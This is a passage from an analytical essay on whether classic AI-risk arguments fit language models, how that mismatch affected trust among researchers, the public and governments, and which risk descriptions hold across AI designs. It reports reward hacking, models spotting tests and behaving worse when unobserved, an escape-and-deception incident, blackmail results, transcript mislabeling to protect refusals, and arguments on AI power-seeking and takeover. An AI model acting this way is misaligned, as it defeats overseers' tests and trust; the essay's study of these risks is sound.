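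Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, disagrees with Turner about which effort was wasted. He regrets the years that he and others spent translating alignment ideas into terms that machine learning researchers would accept. In his account, mainstream machine learning did not accommodate the idea of giving an AI an instruction in English, because a goal was supposed to come from a reward function. It also did not accommodate situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. Alignment researchers had both ideas, and language models proved them useful. Ngo now thinks less of his own best-known paper that attempted such a translation. He makes a partial exception for Owain Evans, whose translation of one idea led to interesting experiments.

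Ngo is right about situational awareness, which has become a standard subject of experiments. The record on instructions is mixed. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by a request, but the programmer he described in 2014 still had to write a formal criterion.

### Words that carry a conclusion with them

Some of the confusion came from vocabulary. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers named part of a program "understand" and then believed it understood something. He advised them to call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. Turner makes the same complaint about alignment research.

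Turner's main example is the word "reward". In the training rule described earlier, the reward mostly controls how far each attempt moves the weights. In ordinary English, a reward is something people want, so "a trained system will seek reward" sounds almost true by definition. The claim sounds like it needs evidence when it is reworded as "a trained system will seek large multipliers on its weight updates". Turner guesses that engineers in the 1950s spoke sensibly of minimizing costs, that reinforcement learning researchers later spoke of maximizing reward, and that Bostrom took the phrase for a prediction.

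OpenAI once trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The agent learned to steer the boat in circles, hitting the same targets again and again, and never finished the race. Every lap earned points, so training directly reinforced circling, and the network did not need to represent the score to learn it.

People use "reward hacking" both for the game-playing AI that drove its boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, and for a future AI that breaks into a computer to raise its own score. Writers have used the boat as evidence that the second will happen, but Turner objects that the causes are different. If the future AI has never tampered with its score before, training can't have strengthened that act, so the AI must have extended something it learned to a new situation. The boat shows that training strengthens whatever scores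 well, including behavior nobody intended, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI will come to care about the score.

The distinction is useful partly because researchers can test it. Højmark and colleagues changed what copies of o3 believed about their grader to look for something the boat did not have, and they found it. This result is awkward for Turner's wider view but supports his point about evidence, because it took a new experiment to show this and more examples of circling boats would not have done so.

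The word "goal" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the objective that developers use in training, the task a user has assigned, or something that the network itself represents and pursues. An argument can shift from the first meaning to the third. Turner quotes the claim that training favors goal-pursuing systems because they efficiently reduce the training penalty, and doubts that it provides more than one bit of evidence. One bit doubles the odds, which would raise the conclusion's probability from, for example, 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 18% (2 to 9).

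Terms can mislead without making AI sound more dangerous. The "Hot Mess" study measured what it called "incoherence", a term that made the models sound too muddled to be a threat until the researchers renamed the measure. Ngo objects to "goal misgeneralization", the usual machine learning name for inner misalignment, because it implies that the training examples had already determined which generalization was correct.

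### The case against the turn to language models

Some researchers think the larger mistake was to abandon the theory. The best-known complaint comes from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favors physics-like approaches. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compared his colleagues to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

Wentworth imagined two newcomers to alignment research. Alice works on getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when its sensors have been tampered with. After a few months she correctly realizes she is getting nowhere and moves to policy. Bob works on debate and has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not his problem matters. Wentworth added that people flinch from hard problems and then find reasons to work on easier ones,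 and that a company racing to build AI will prefer whichever safety theory lets it continue. He wanted to recruit people with roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist.

The story about Alice and Bob describes a real danger in any field where nobody can measure progress on the main problem. Wentworth acknowledged that it doesn't show Bob's problem is unimportant. He assumed that most of the field was searching in the wrong place and referred readers elsewhere for the argument. One reviewer replied that much of what he called streetlighting was sensible attention to problems people can solve, and that he was wrong about the technical background of new researchers. The streetlighting criticism also applies to theorists. Soares and Fallenstein openly chose problems that were tractable in 2014, which meant mathematics about ideal agents because there were no capable systems to experiment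 on.

The theorists' better argument is that their work concerns later and stronger systems. An AI that can examine and redesign itself may come to resemble a utility maximizer more closely than today's models do, and experiments on today's models can't rule that out. Another comment on Wentworth's postmortem blames MIRI for discouraging theoretical work. According to the comment, when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. A skeptic commenting on Ngo's retrospective thought that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. One reply was that physics would have seemed too complicated before Newton, and another commenter wrote that only a few people have come close to trying to find such a theory. Ngo hopes that such a theory could help align neural networks that people built without understanding them,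 a possibility he thinks both MIRI and its critics neglected.

The turn to language models also had a downside. In the next part of his retrospective, Ngo describes how researchers worried about alignment developed training from human feedback at OpenAI. The work led to ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into building more capable AI. Paul Christiano, who had led much of the early research, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good sample conversations instead. Ngo finds this hard to believe because OpenAI's human raters strongly preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained from human feedback, to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger.

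## Effects on credibility with researchers, the public and governments

Critics point out that language models don't fit the paperclip maximizer and similar stories, and some people say this mismatch has made audiences trust the AI risk field less. There is some evidence of distrust among researchers and politicians, and much less evidence of it among the public, but no study has traced any of this distrust to the mismatch.

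### Critics who cite the mismatch

The most prominent critic is Amodei, who wrote that the single-goal assumption is one place where practice has "diverged from the simple theoretical model". He also wrote that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily a clean-sounding story can turn out to be wrong. Heylighen, Barnett and Turner have publicly made related criticisms.

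Less famous researchers make the same point. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another said it was the idea that people who warn of catastrophe are "talking exclusively about LLMs" (large language models).

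But the public hears other objections more often than the mismatch. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) picked out the three they considered most popular in the media: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the danger comes from human failings, and that people will have many chances to intervene. Their closest example to the mismatch is a remark by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told *El País* in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". She was denying the strong orthogonality thesis, and her objection would apply to any kind of AI.

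Other critics object to the argument's age. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) complained that two much-discussed publications of 2025, the forecast *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, rest on reasoning from the statistician I. J. Good in 1965 and Bostrom in 2014. In that reasoning, AI repeatedly improves itself in an intelligence explosion, becomes superintelligent and proves lethally misaligned. The old stories are still in use. Swoboda and colleagues began their summary of the case for concern with King Midas, whose wish for a golden touch turned his food to gold.

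### Machine learning researchers

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. Gates asked the researchers about two parts of the classic argument: that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers split on both. Doubters replied that ordinary development would solve alignment problems, that testing would catch faults, or that nobody would design an objective that led to such trouble. The last reply accepts the classic assumption that designers give the machine its objective, and disputes only whether they would choose a dangerous one.

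These interviews count against the claim about causes, because many researchers doubted the argument before chatbots gave them a new reason to. The interviews also show that the argument could persuade people. When Gates contacted the participants again five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work because of the interview. But a long conversation with a well-informed person is a favorable setting for persuasion, and there was no comparison group.

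Gates also helped run *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a pilot study in which about 28 researchers rated eight introductions to AI risk. They preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers. They rated blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt highest and Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI lowest. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

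The participants seem to have objected to a style of argument more than to a particular theory. An outdated picture of AI doesn't explain this ranking. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning, the method behind language models, came second to last. Russell's 2014 essay, which contains his line about getting exactly what you ask for, did better. However, the sample was small, and the top two readings scored 5.7 and 5.4 out of 7 for how much people liked them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also knew who had written what, and the runner-up was a talk by Gates.

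Field's survey had a larger sample and assigned readings at random. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, two thirds of them from academics and about 9% from AI safety researchers. Of those who answered, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate such risks.

Only 21% of the experts surveyed knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The survey's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Most of these experts had never learned the theory, so the gap between it and the behavior of language models can't be the main source of their doubt, although some may know the paperclip story without knowing the term.

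Field suggested that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but his evidence is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Skepticism may also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find a subject implausible tend not to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than anyone else, which would produce some correlation even if learning the vocabulary changed nobody's mind.

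For the experiment, each participant read one of four passages:

- Russell's 2014 essay
- Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction

Opinions barely changed, and Field found no significant difference between the groups. Participants rated Russell's essay the most convincing, so the text closest to the old teaching examples did at least as well as the others. But only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 per passage. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. That would be a very large effect for five minutes of reading, so Field could easily have missed a smaller one.

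In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes. Among other things, Kestin asked whether models trained on human data might be better able to interpret human values than earlier kinds of AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

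Kestin and Soares suggest that the question about language models may have mattered more to the experts. Their study is the closest anyone has come to measuring the effect of the mismatch, but the result is very weak. Only two experts changed their minds, and if each had been equally likely to move up or down, both would have moved down a quarter of the time. The discussion also covered many other points, the audience was unusually worried to begin with, and the speaker co-wrote the study.

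Some researchers openly distrust the field's work for other reasons. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich complained that many questions in a survey of his colleagues were written from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions.

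### The public

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. One was a short version of the classic argument, which also appears in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*.

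This argument was middling at raising people's estimates. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised them more, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst. The appeal mentioned experts who put the probability of extinction at around 5%. One reader pointed out that this figure may have lowered people's estimates, since the participants' average was already 24%. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates after reading an argument, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them.

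Two other results should make us cautious about all such tests. People rated a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven. The first poll also presented counterarguments with each argument, and 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. An argument can evidently be less persuasive when people hear an objection with it, though AI Impacts did not test the objection about language models by itself.

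Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on six themes with a sample of 1,063 Americans, asking which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The method gives only a ranking, so a message in last place may still persuade people.

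Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public in favor of regulation, attribute this result to psychology. In their view, people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The researchers also think killer robots and other film clichés make an AI takeover seem like a subject for superhero stories. If they are right, it would be hard to persuade the public of existential risk even if the classic theory had described language models perfectly.

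A real event can overcome some of this resistance. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups from July and August 2026. The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second-round script instead described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and practiced deception, in an incident involving Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risk had seemed like conjecture to people in the first round, but now it seemed plausible to them.

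The second-round script included an acknowledgment that the danger sounds like Hollywood, and participants responded with references to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Engagious lists six such references, and the paperclip maximizer isn't among them. Most people's idea of a dangerous machine probably comes from films. If so, the flaws in a philosophical thought experiment would do little to raise or lower public trust. The discussions were small and the script changed between rounds, so they are better evidence of how people talk about the subject than of how large the effect was.

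Many critics also worried that stories about extinction would make people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophes without lowering concern about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't settle whether such stories affect what institutions fund and regulate.

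Public concern about AI was high in late 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, and about eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Two years earlier, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) had found that American voters considered a set of 18 AI risks more likely and more serious than experts did.

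These polls measured only worry about AI. They suggest that public belief in its dangers hasn't collapsed, but they can't show whether alignment researchers have gained or lost trust, because people can worry about AI and still think poorly of those who study its risks. Concern can also be shallow. When Trippenbach's colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

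### Governments

Turner supported his worries about AI policy by citing a complaint from several members of Congress about the National Institute of Standards and Technology's role in AI safety. The representatives described findings from the AI safety community as "often self-referential" and lacking the quality that comes from revising work after experts criticize it.

This is evidence of distrust within a government, but the complaint is about how researchers check their work. The quoted passage does not mention paperclips, utility maximizers or language models. The lack of outside review may still have contributed to both the distrust and the errors that Turner later found in the classic argument. Much of that argument appeared on mailing lists, blogs and wikis, where the writers mostly answered one another, and outside reviewers might have caught some of the errors.

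David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, declared in August 2025 that the "doomer" narratives of a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind, had been wrong. He argued that the leading models were in fact performing about equally well. Sacks was criticizing a real part of the classic argument, Bostrom's idea that superintelligence might arrive suddenly and without rivals. But his criticism was about speed and competition, and did not depend on whether an AI has one goal or many. It was also premature, since nobody had yet built the kind of system whose takeoff Bostrom described.

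Amodei gives the fullest account of a backlash. It seems to him that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people got the most attention, often through sensational social media accounts. They used off-putting language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and they demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made polarization and then gridlock inevitable. By 2025 and 2026, in his view, the opportunities of AI rather than its risks were driving many political decisions.

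Amodei's remark about science fiction is the best support in these accounts for blaming the old stories, because a galaxy full of paperclips does sound like science fiction. But he made this complaint separately from his criticism of the single-goal assumption. A bizarre story can put officials off even if it describes AI correctly, and a more accurate story might have sounded just as strange. Amodei also gives no data on why officials changed their minds, and the company he runs has an interest in how strict the rules are.

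Governments were paying plenty of attention to AI risk by the end of 2026. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon improve itself without human direction. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These warnings owe something to the classic literature, since self-improving AI is one of the oldest ideas in the subject, but neither requires a machine with a single fixed goal. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) observed that loss of control had been "the stuff of science fiction" and was becoming a more pressing concern.

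### Other explanations for lost trust

The timing suggests that the mismatch between the classic arguments and language models was not the main cause of the political backlash. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so by that spring millions of people had talked to an AI that was nothing like a paperclip maximizer. If that had discredited the warnings, concern should have fallen. But in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without describing how it might happen. In a poll of 1,001 American voters that July, which Kestin and Soares cite, 70% agreed with the statement. The mismatch could still have had a delayed effect as experts worked out what language models implied for the theory, but other causes fit the timing better.

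Failed forecasts are one cause of lost credibility. Sacks criticized a forecast, and several experts in Field's survey ridiculed attempts to predict general AI by extending a line on a graph. Other forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems could win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected. Skeptics who said in 2023 that such abilities were far away have lost some credibility too.

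Extreme demands are another possible cause, and the one Amodei stresses. Somebody who hears a call to halt AI development may reject the argument behind it because accepting it would mean giving up so much. This could happen as easily with a sound argument as with an outdated one. An official who doesn't want a halt also has a motive to look for flaws in the argument, and may cite its mismatch with language models to justify a decision already made for other reasons.

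Partisanship affects opinions of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and Engagious found that the same warnings from company leaders convinced one side and not the other. Democrats and Republicans have had access to the same chatbots, so the chatbots' behavior alone doesn't explain the gap. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, an argument that doesn't depend on how an AI gets its goals.

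Finally, companies that build AI have money at stake. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the technology lobby and to new super PACs (political committees that can spend without limit) that aim to elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI. They argue that such interests largely decide what happens when the public doesn't rank an issue highly. In their five-country survey, 42% of people believed that AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% believed they do. Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from the people who run these companies, so distrust of the companies can lead people to distrust the warnings too.

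All of these could be at work together, and the mismatch may strengthen some of them. For instance, a lobbyist can quote Amodei on the flaws in the pessimists' theory. The charge that MIRI reinterpreted its past claims might also have hurt its reputation among people who follow such disputes, a much smaller group than the public or Congress.

### What a vivid story gains

We have to weigh any loss of trust against what the stories achieved. People remember the paperclip maximizer and retell it so often that language models have learned it too. Trippenbach and colleagues write that early warnings of mortal danger moved members of the AI safety community, themselves included, to act. They think people who respond this way are unusual, so a story could do badly in an opinion poll and still recruit a few hundred people who build a research field.

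Experiments on other topics suggest that stories can make a remote danger feel closer. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies, on either science funding (1,007 participants) or the cybersecurity of satellites (894). They felt closer to the risk than people who read a text by an expert, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. The effect on support for policies was 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites, so feeling close to a risk doesn't reliably lead people to support a policy.

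Stories can also help people think of more kinds of harm. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted participants' answers into 17 types of harm and measured how evenly they were spread, using Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answers of type *i*. Entropy was 2.3 for people who got no story, 2.9 for those who got one, and 3.7 for those who also discussed it interactively. These figures correspond to an even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 types of harm.

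Neither experiment used a story like the paperclip maximizer, which isn't about the listener's own life and describes only one kind of disaster. The benefits in those experiments may come from features it lacks. A single famous story might even narrow people's idea of how AI could go wrong, as when someone rejects AI risk because chatbots aren't trying to make paperclips.

### How to measure the net effect

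A suitable experiment would randomly give people one of two introductions to AI risk, either the paperclip story or an account of a real failure such as reward hacking, with the same length and conclusion. Half of each group would then read the objection about language models. The other half would read something neutral. Everyone would then rate their trust in alignment researchers from 0 to 100. Invented results might look like this:

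| Introduction | Trust without the objection | Trust after the objection | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip story | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Real failure | 58 | 54 | 4 |

The mismatch lowers trust by an extra 12 − 4 = 8 points, the difference between the two falls. The net effect also depends on how many people hear the objection. If a share *q* of the audience hears it, average trust is 60 − 12*q* with the paperclip story and 58 − 4*q* with the real failure. The two are equal when *q* = 0.25. In this example, the paperclip story leaves average trust higher only if fewer than a quarter of the audience hears the objection. It is therefore the worse choice for machine learning researchers, since nearly all of them will hear it.

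If trust scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment with about 300 people in each of the four groups would have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference between the falls in trust. Detecting a 2.5-point difference would take about 3,100 people per group. Samples of the public of roughly this size are feasible. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research on metaphors and other ways of presenting AI that included 8,255 Americans. Researchers are harder to recruit. At Field's response rate of about 10%, even the smaller experiment would need about 12,000 invitations. The experimenters should also contact participants again after several months, as Gates did, to see which story they remember and whether their trust has recovered.

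Recruitment needs a different method, because few people change careers after hearing a story. If one listener in 1,000 did, a group of 3,100 would contain about three recruits, too few to compare with another group. Universities could instead randomize which introduction their AI courses use and follow the students for several years. Asking people who already work on alignment what first interested them would be cheaper, but it would miss everyone the story had put off.

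## Which descriptions of the risk hold across different kinds of AI

Language models may not be the last kind of AI that people build, and a warning written to fit them could go out of date just as the paperclip maximizer did. Three questions help to sort out which descriptions of the risk depend on a particular design:

- What must be true of the system's design or training for the description to apply?
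- What observation would count against it?
- Did its defenders have to reinterpret it when language models arrived?

A description that makes fewer assumptions applies to more systems. But making a claim vaguer also removes assumptions, so a useful description has to rule something out. Reinterpreting a claim suggests that its original wording misled people, though the claim can still be true, since scientists often revise good theories. Some of the descriptions in the table date from 2025 or 2026, so language models could not have surprised their defenders.

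| Description | Assumption about the system | What would count against it | Reinterpreted for language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal genie | It plans well but takes requests at their literal wording | Capable systems usually act on what people meant | Yes, as a point about the complexity of values |
| Randomly drawn goal | Training barely constrains its goals | Its goals resemble those in its training material | Partly; some defenders rely on weaker versions |
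| Single-goal maximizer | One fixed score governs everything it does | It grows more capable without a goal common to all its tasks | Yes, as a simplification for teaching |
| Optimization of a flawed measure | Developers select its behavior with a score that omits something | Harder optimization doesn't widen the gap between score and real value | Slightly; the flaw moved from the wish to the training score |
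| Undetermined behavior in new situations | It learns from a limited set of examples | Separately trained copies behave alike, and well, in unfamiliar situations | No |
| Conflict between capable agents | It has lasting interests and the power to defend them | Capable agents keep giving way when their interests clash with ours | Too recent |
| Gradual loss of human influence | It can replace people in most kinds of work | People can still take decisions back after AI has taken over most of the work | Too recent, though older versions exist |
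| Intelligence, agency, coherence and poor control | It has all four properties | Serious misbehavior nearly vanishes in new situations as capability grows | Too recent; partly a response to language models |

### The genie, the random goal and the maximizer

The literal genie describes language models poorly because they usually work out what people mean, though it could still fit some future machine that takes formal commands. The idea that an AI's goals are drawn at random doesn't fit a system whose goals start from human writing. Carlsmith's "hazy" counting argument holds up better because it claims only that there are many ways a model could become a schemer.

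An AI may seek power even if it is not a maximizer. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) considered an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose behavior comes from many competing habits rather than one goal. An AGI here is a system better than humans at virtually every kind of thinking. They argued that such a system would almost certainly be able to plan, since planning helps with so many tasks, and that a planner can notice when power would be useful. Even without planning, it might have picked up habits of gaining power because they worked in training. They also noted that humans are not perfect maximizers, yet plausibly many would take control of humanity if they could do it securely.

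This argument shows only that an incentive exists, and agents with other values often ignore incentives, as Thorstad does when he leaves the bank alone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that confirming their view would take extensive empirical evidence. Developers could already use their distinction between open-ended and closed goals. An open-ended goal such as "maximize pleasure" has no limit in time or space, so extreme power would always help an agent pursue it. A closed goal such as "have fun tonight" gives an agent much less reason to seek that power.

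### Optimizing a flawed measure

The broom, the circling boat and the coding agent that writes a special case for one test are very different machines, but in each case something selects actions by a score that omits things people care about.

How much harm comes from optimizing an imperfect measure depends on the measure's errors. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a system picks the highest-scoring of 10 plans, that plan has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. If it picks from 1,000 plans, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. The larger search roughly doubles both the real benefit and the amount by which the score exaggerates it. An argument that optimizing an imperfect measure must end badly therefore has to defend a further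 assumption, such as that the largest errors are far bigger than the largest real gains.

*Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) argued that misalignment doesn't depend on one training method. GPT-3 learned only to predict text, ChatGPT also learned from human ratings, and the boat-racing agent learned from points, yet all three did things their designers didn't want. Dung distinguished this from incompetence. Finishing the race is easier than finding the loop the boat agent used to score points, and a weaker agent might never have found it.

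Dung's definition of misalignment partly explains this result. He says a system has a goal if assuming that goal helps people predict its behavior, and he calls the system misaligned to the extent that the goal differs from what its designers want. This definition is so broad that some misalignment is almost guaranteed, and the interesting question is how severe it is. He also observes that misaligned systems tend to be less useful, which gives companies a reason to fix the faults their customers notice.

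### Behavior that training leaves undetermined

Developers can train a system on only a limited number of situations, and different rules can produce the same decisions in all of them. Suppose a company trains an agent to process expense claims, and the training claims above $1,000 happen to be exactly the ones without receipts. An agent that rejects large claims and an agent that rejects claims without receipts will make identical decisions during training. They will disagree when somebody later submits a $5,000 claim with a receipt.

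This example applies to any system that learns from examples, whether or not it is a maximizer, desires reward or even has a goal. The claim is also weaker than the idea of a random draw of goals. Training may strongly favor the sensible rule, but the company can't tell from a good score which rule the system has learned. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2006 about a learner quite unlike a language model, using a smiley-face puzzle with three marked smiles, and nobody has had to reinterpret it since.

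More testing only partly solves the problem. If an agent makes no serious mistake in *n* independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 3,000 serious mistakes in 10 million decisions. The limit holds only if the agent's later decisions resemble the tests.

Amodei argues that this problem will probably grow because a system that becomes more powerful than people could do far more than before, including hiding its actions. Developers can't safely test an AI in a situation where it really could take over. They can simulate one, but the model may detect this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that some of its tests were tests, and when Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse.

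Researchers could test this description by training several copies of a model from different random starting points until they score equally well, then putting them in deliberately strange situations. They would record how often the copies disagree with one another and how often they do something the developers would reject. If both rates fell toward zero as models improved, training would be determining more of a model's behavior than the description implies. Some evidence already points this way. Amodei reports that training a model's general character carries over to new situations surprisingly well, and the blackmail results for Claude Opus 4.5 are consistent with this, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse outside familiar scenarios.

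### Conflict between capable agents

The 2025 AI Frontiers essay that the law professor Peter Salib co-wrote starts from the fact that people rob each other and fight wars. By the same reasoning, even an AI with fairly decent, humanlike goals would compete with people for scarce resources. Each side could cooperate or try to dominate, and its better choice would depend on what it expected the other to do.

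A simple game illustrates the argument, with invented payoffs for one side:

| | The other side cooperates | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Attack | 3 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the other side cooperates, cooperating is worth 4*p* on average and attacking is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Cooperating is better only when *p* is above 1/2, so two sides that both prefer peace may fight because neither trusts the other enough.

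Salib and his co-author would give sufficiently capable AI systems the legal right to make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits, so that they had something to gain from peace. If trade raised the payoff of mutual cooperation from 4 to 8, cooperating would be better whenever *p* exceeded 1/6. The proposal looks weaker if one side becomes vastly stronger. If attacking a peaceful neighbor had a payoff of 5, and mutual cooperation still only 4, attacking would be the better choice whatever the other side was expected to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect roughly this imbalance, because a sufficiently superior AGI could easily disempower humanity.

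The argument applies however developers build the AI, as long as the AI has interests that outlast its current task. There isn't much evidence of such interests. The closest thing to a conflict of interest in the experiments is Claude Opus 4.8 mislabeling transcripts to protect refusals it apparently approved of. Salib has used similar reasoning to reach a more comforting conclusion. An AI can't be sure that a more powerful successor will share its goals, so it may decline to build one for the same reason that people should hesitate.

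### Gradual loss of human influence

In the catastrophe that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe, no AI system has to scheme, seize power or even disobey. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these institutions on course deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the institutions need human work and thought.
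3. If AI does the work instead, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The damage spreads between institutions, as when companies use their profits to lobby for weaker rules.
6. If enough institutions drift at once, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

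About 60% of American national income goes to labor, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Workers can strike, and governments that depend on their taxes have a reason to keep them reasonably content. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do so. It could share out the money, but citizens would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think companies and countries that insist on keeping people in charge will tend to lose to those that don't. People might remain rich in the early stages, which would make their loss of influence harder to notice.

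The argument's only technical assumption is that AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most roles. Language models, robots or some later invention could each satisfy it. The idea also predates today's chatbots. Bostrom wrote in 2002 about competition slowly eroding human values, and in 2019 Christiano described a gradual catastrophe in which machine learning makes society better at getting what it can measure.

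Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He finds it implausible that a society would slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition, because people organize, strike, vote and sometimes riot. He expects major social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist.

A toy model clarifies what they disagree about. Let *x* be the share of important decisions that people have handed to AI. Competitive pressure *a* increases it and opposition *b* reduces it:

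d*x*/d*t* = *a* *x*(1 − *x*) − *b* *x*

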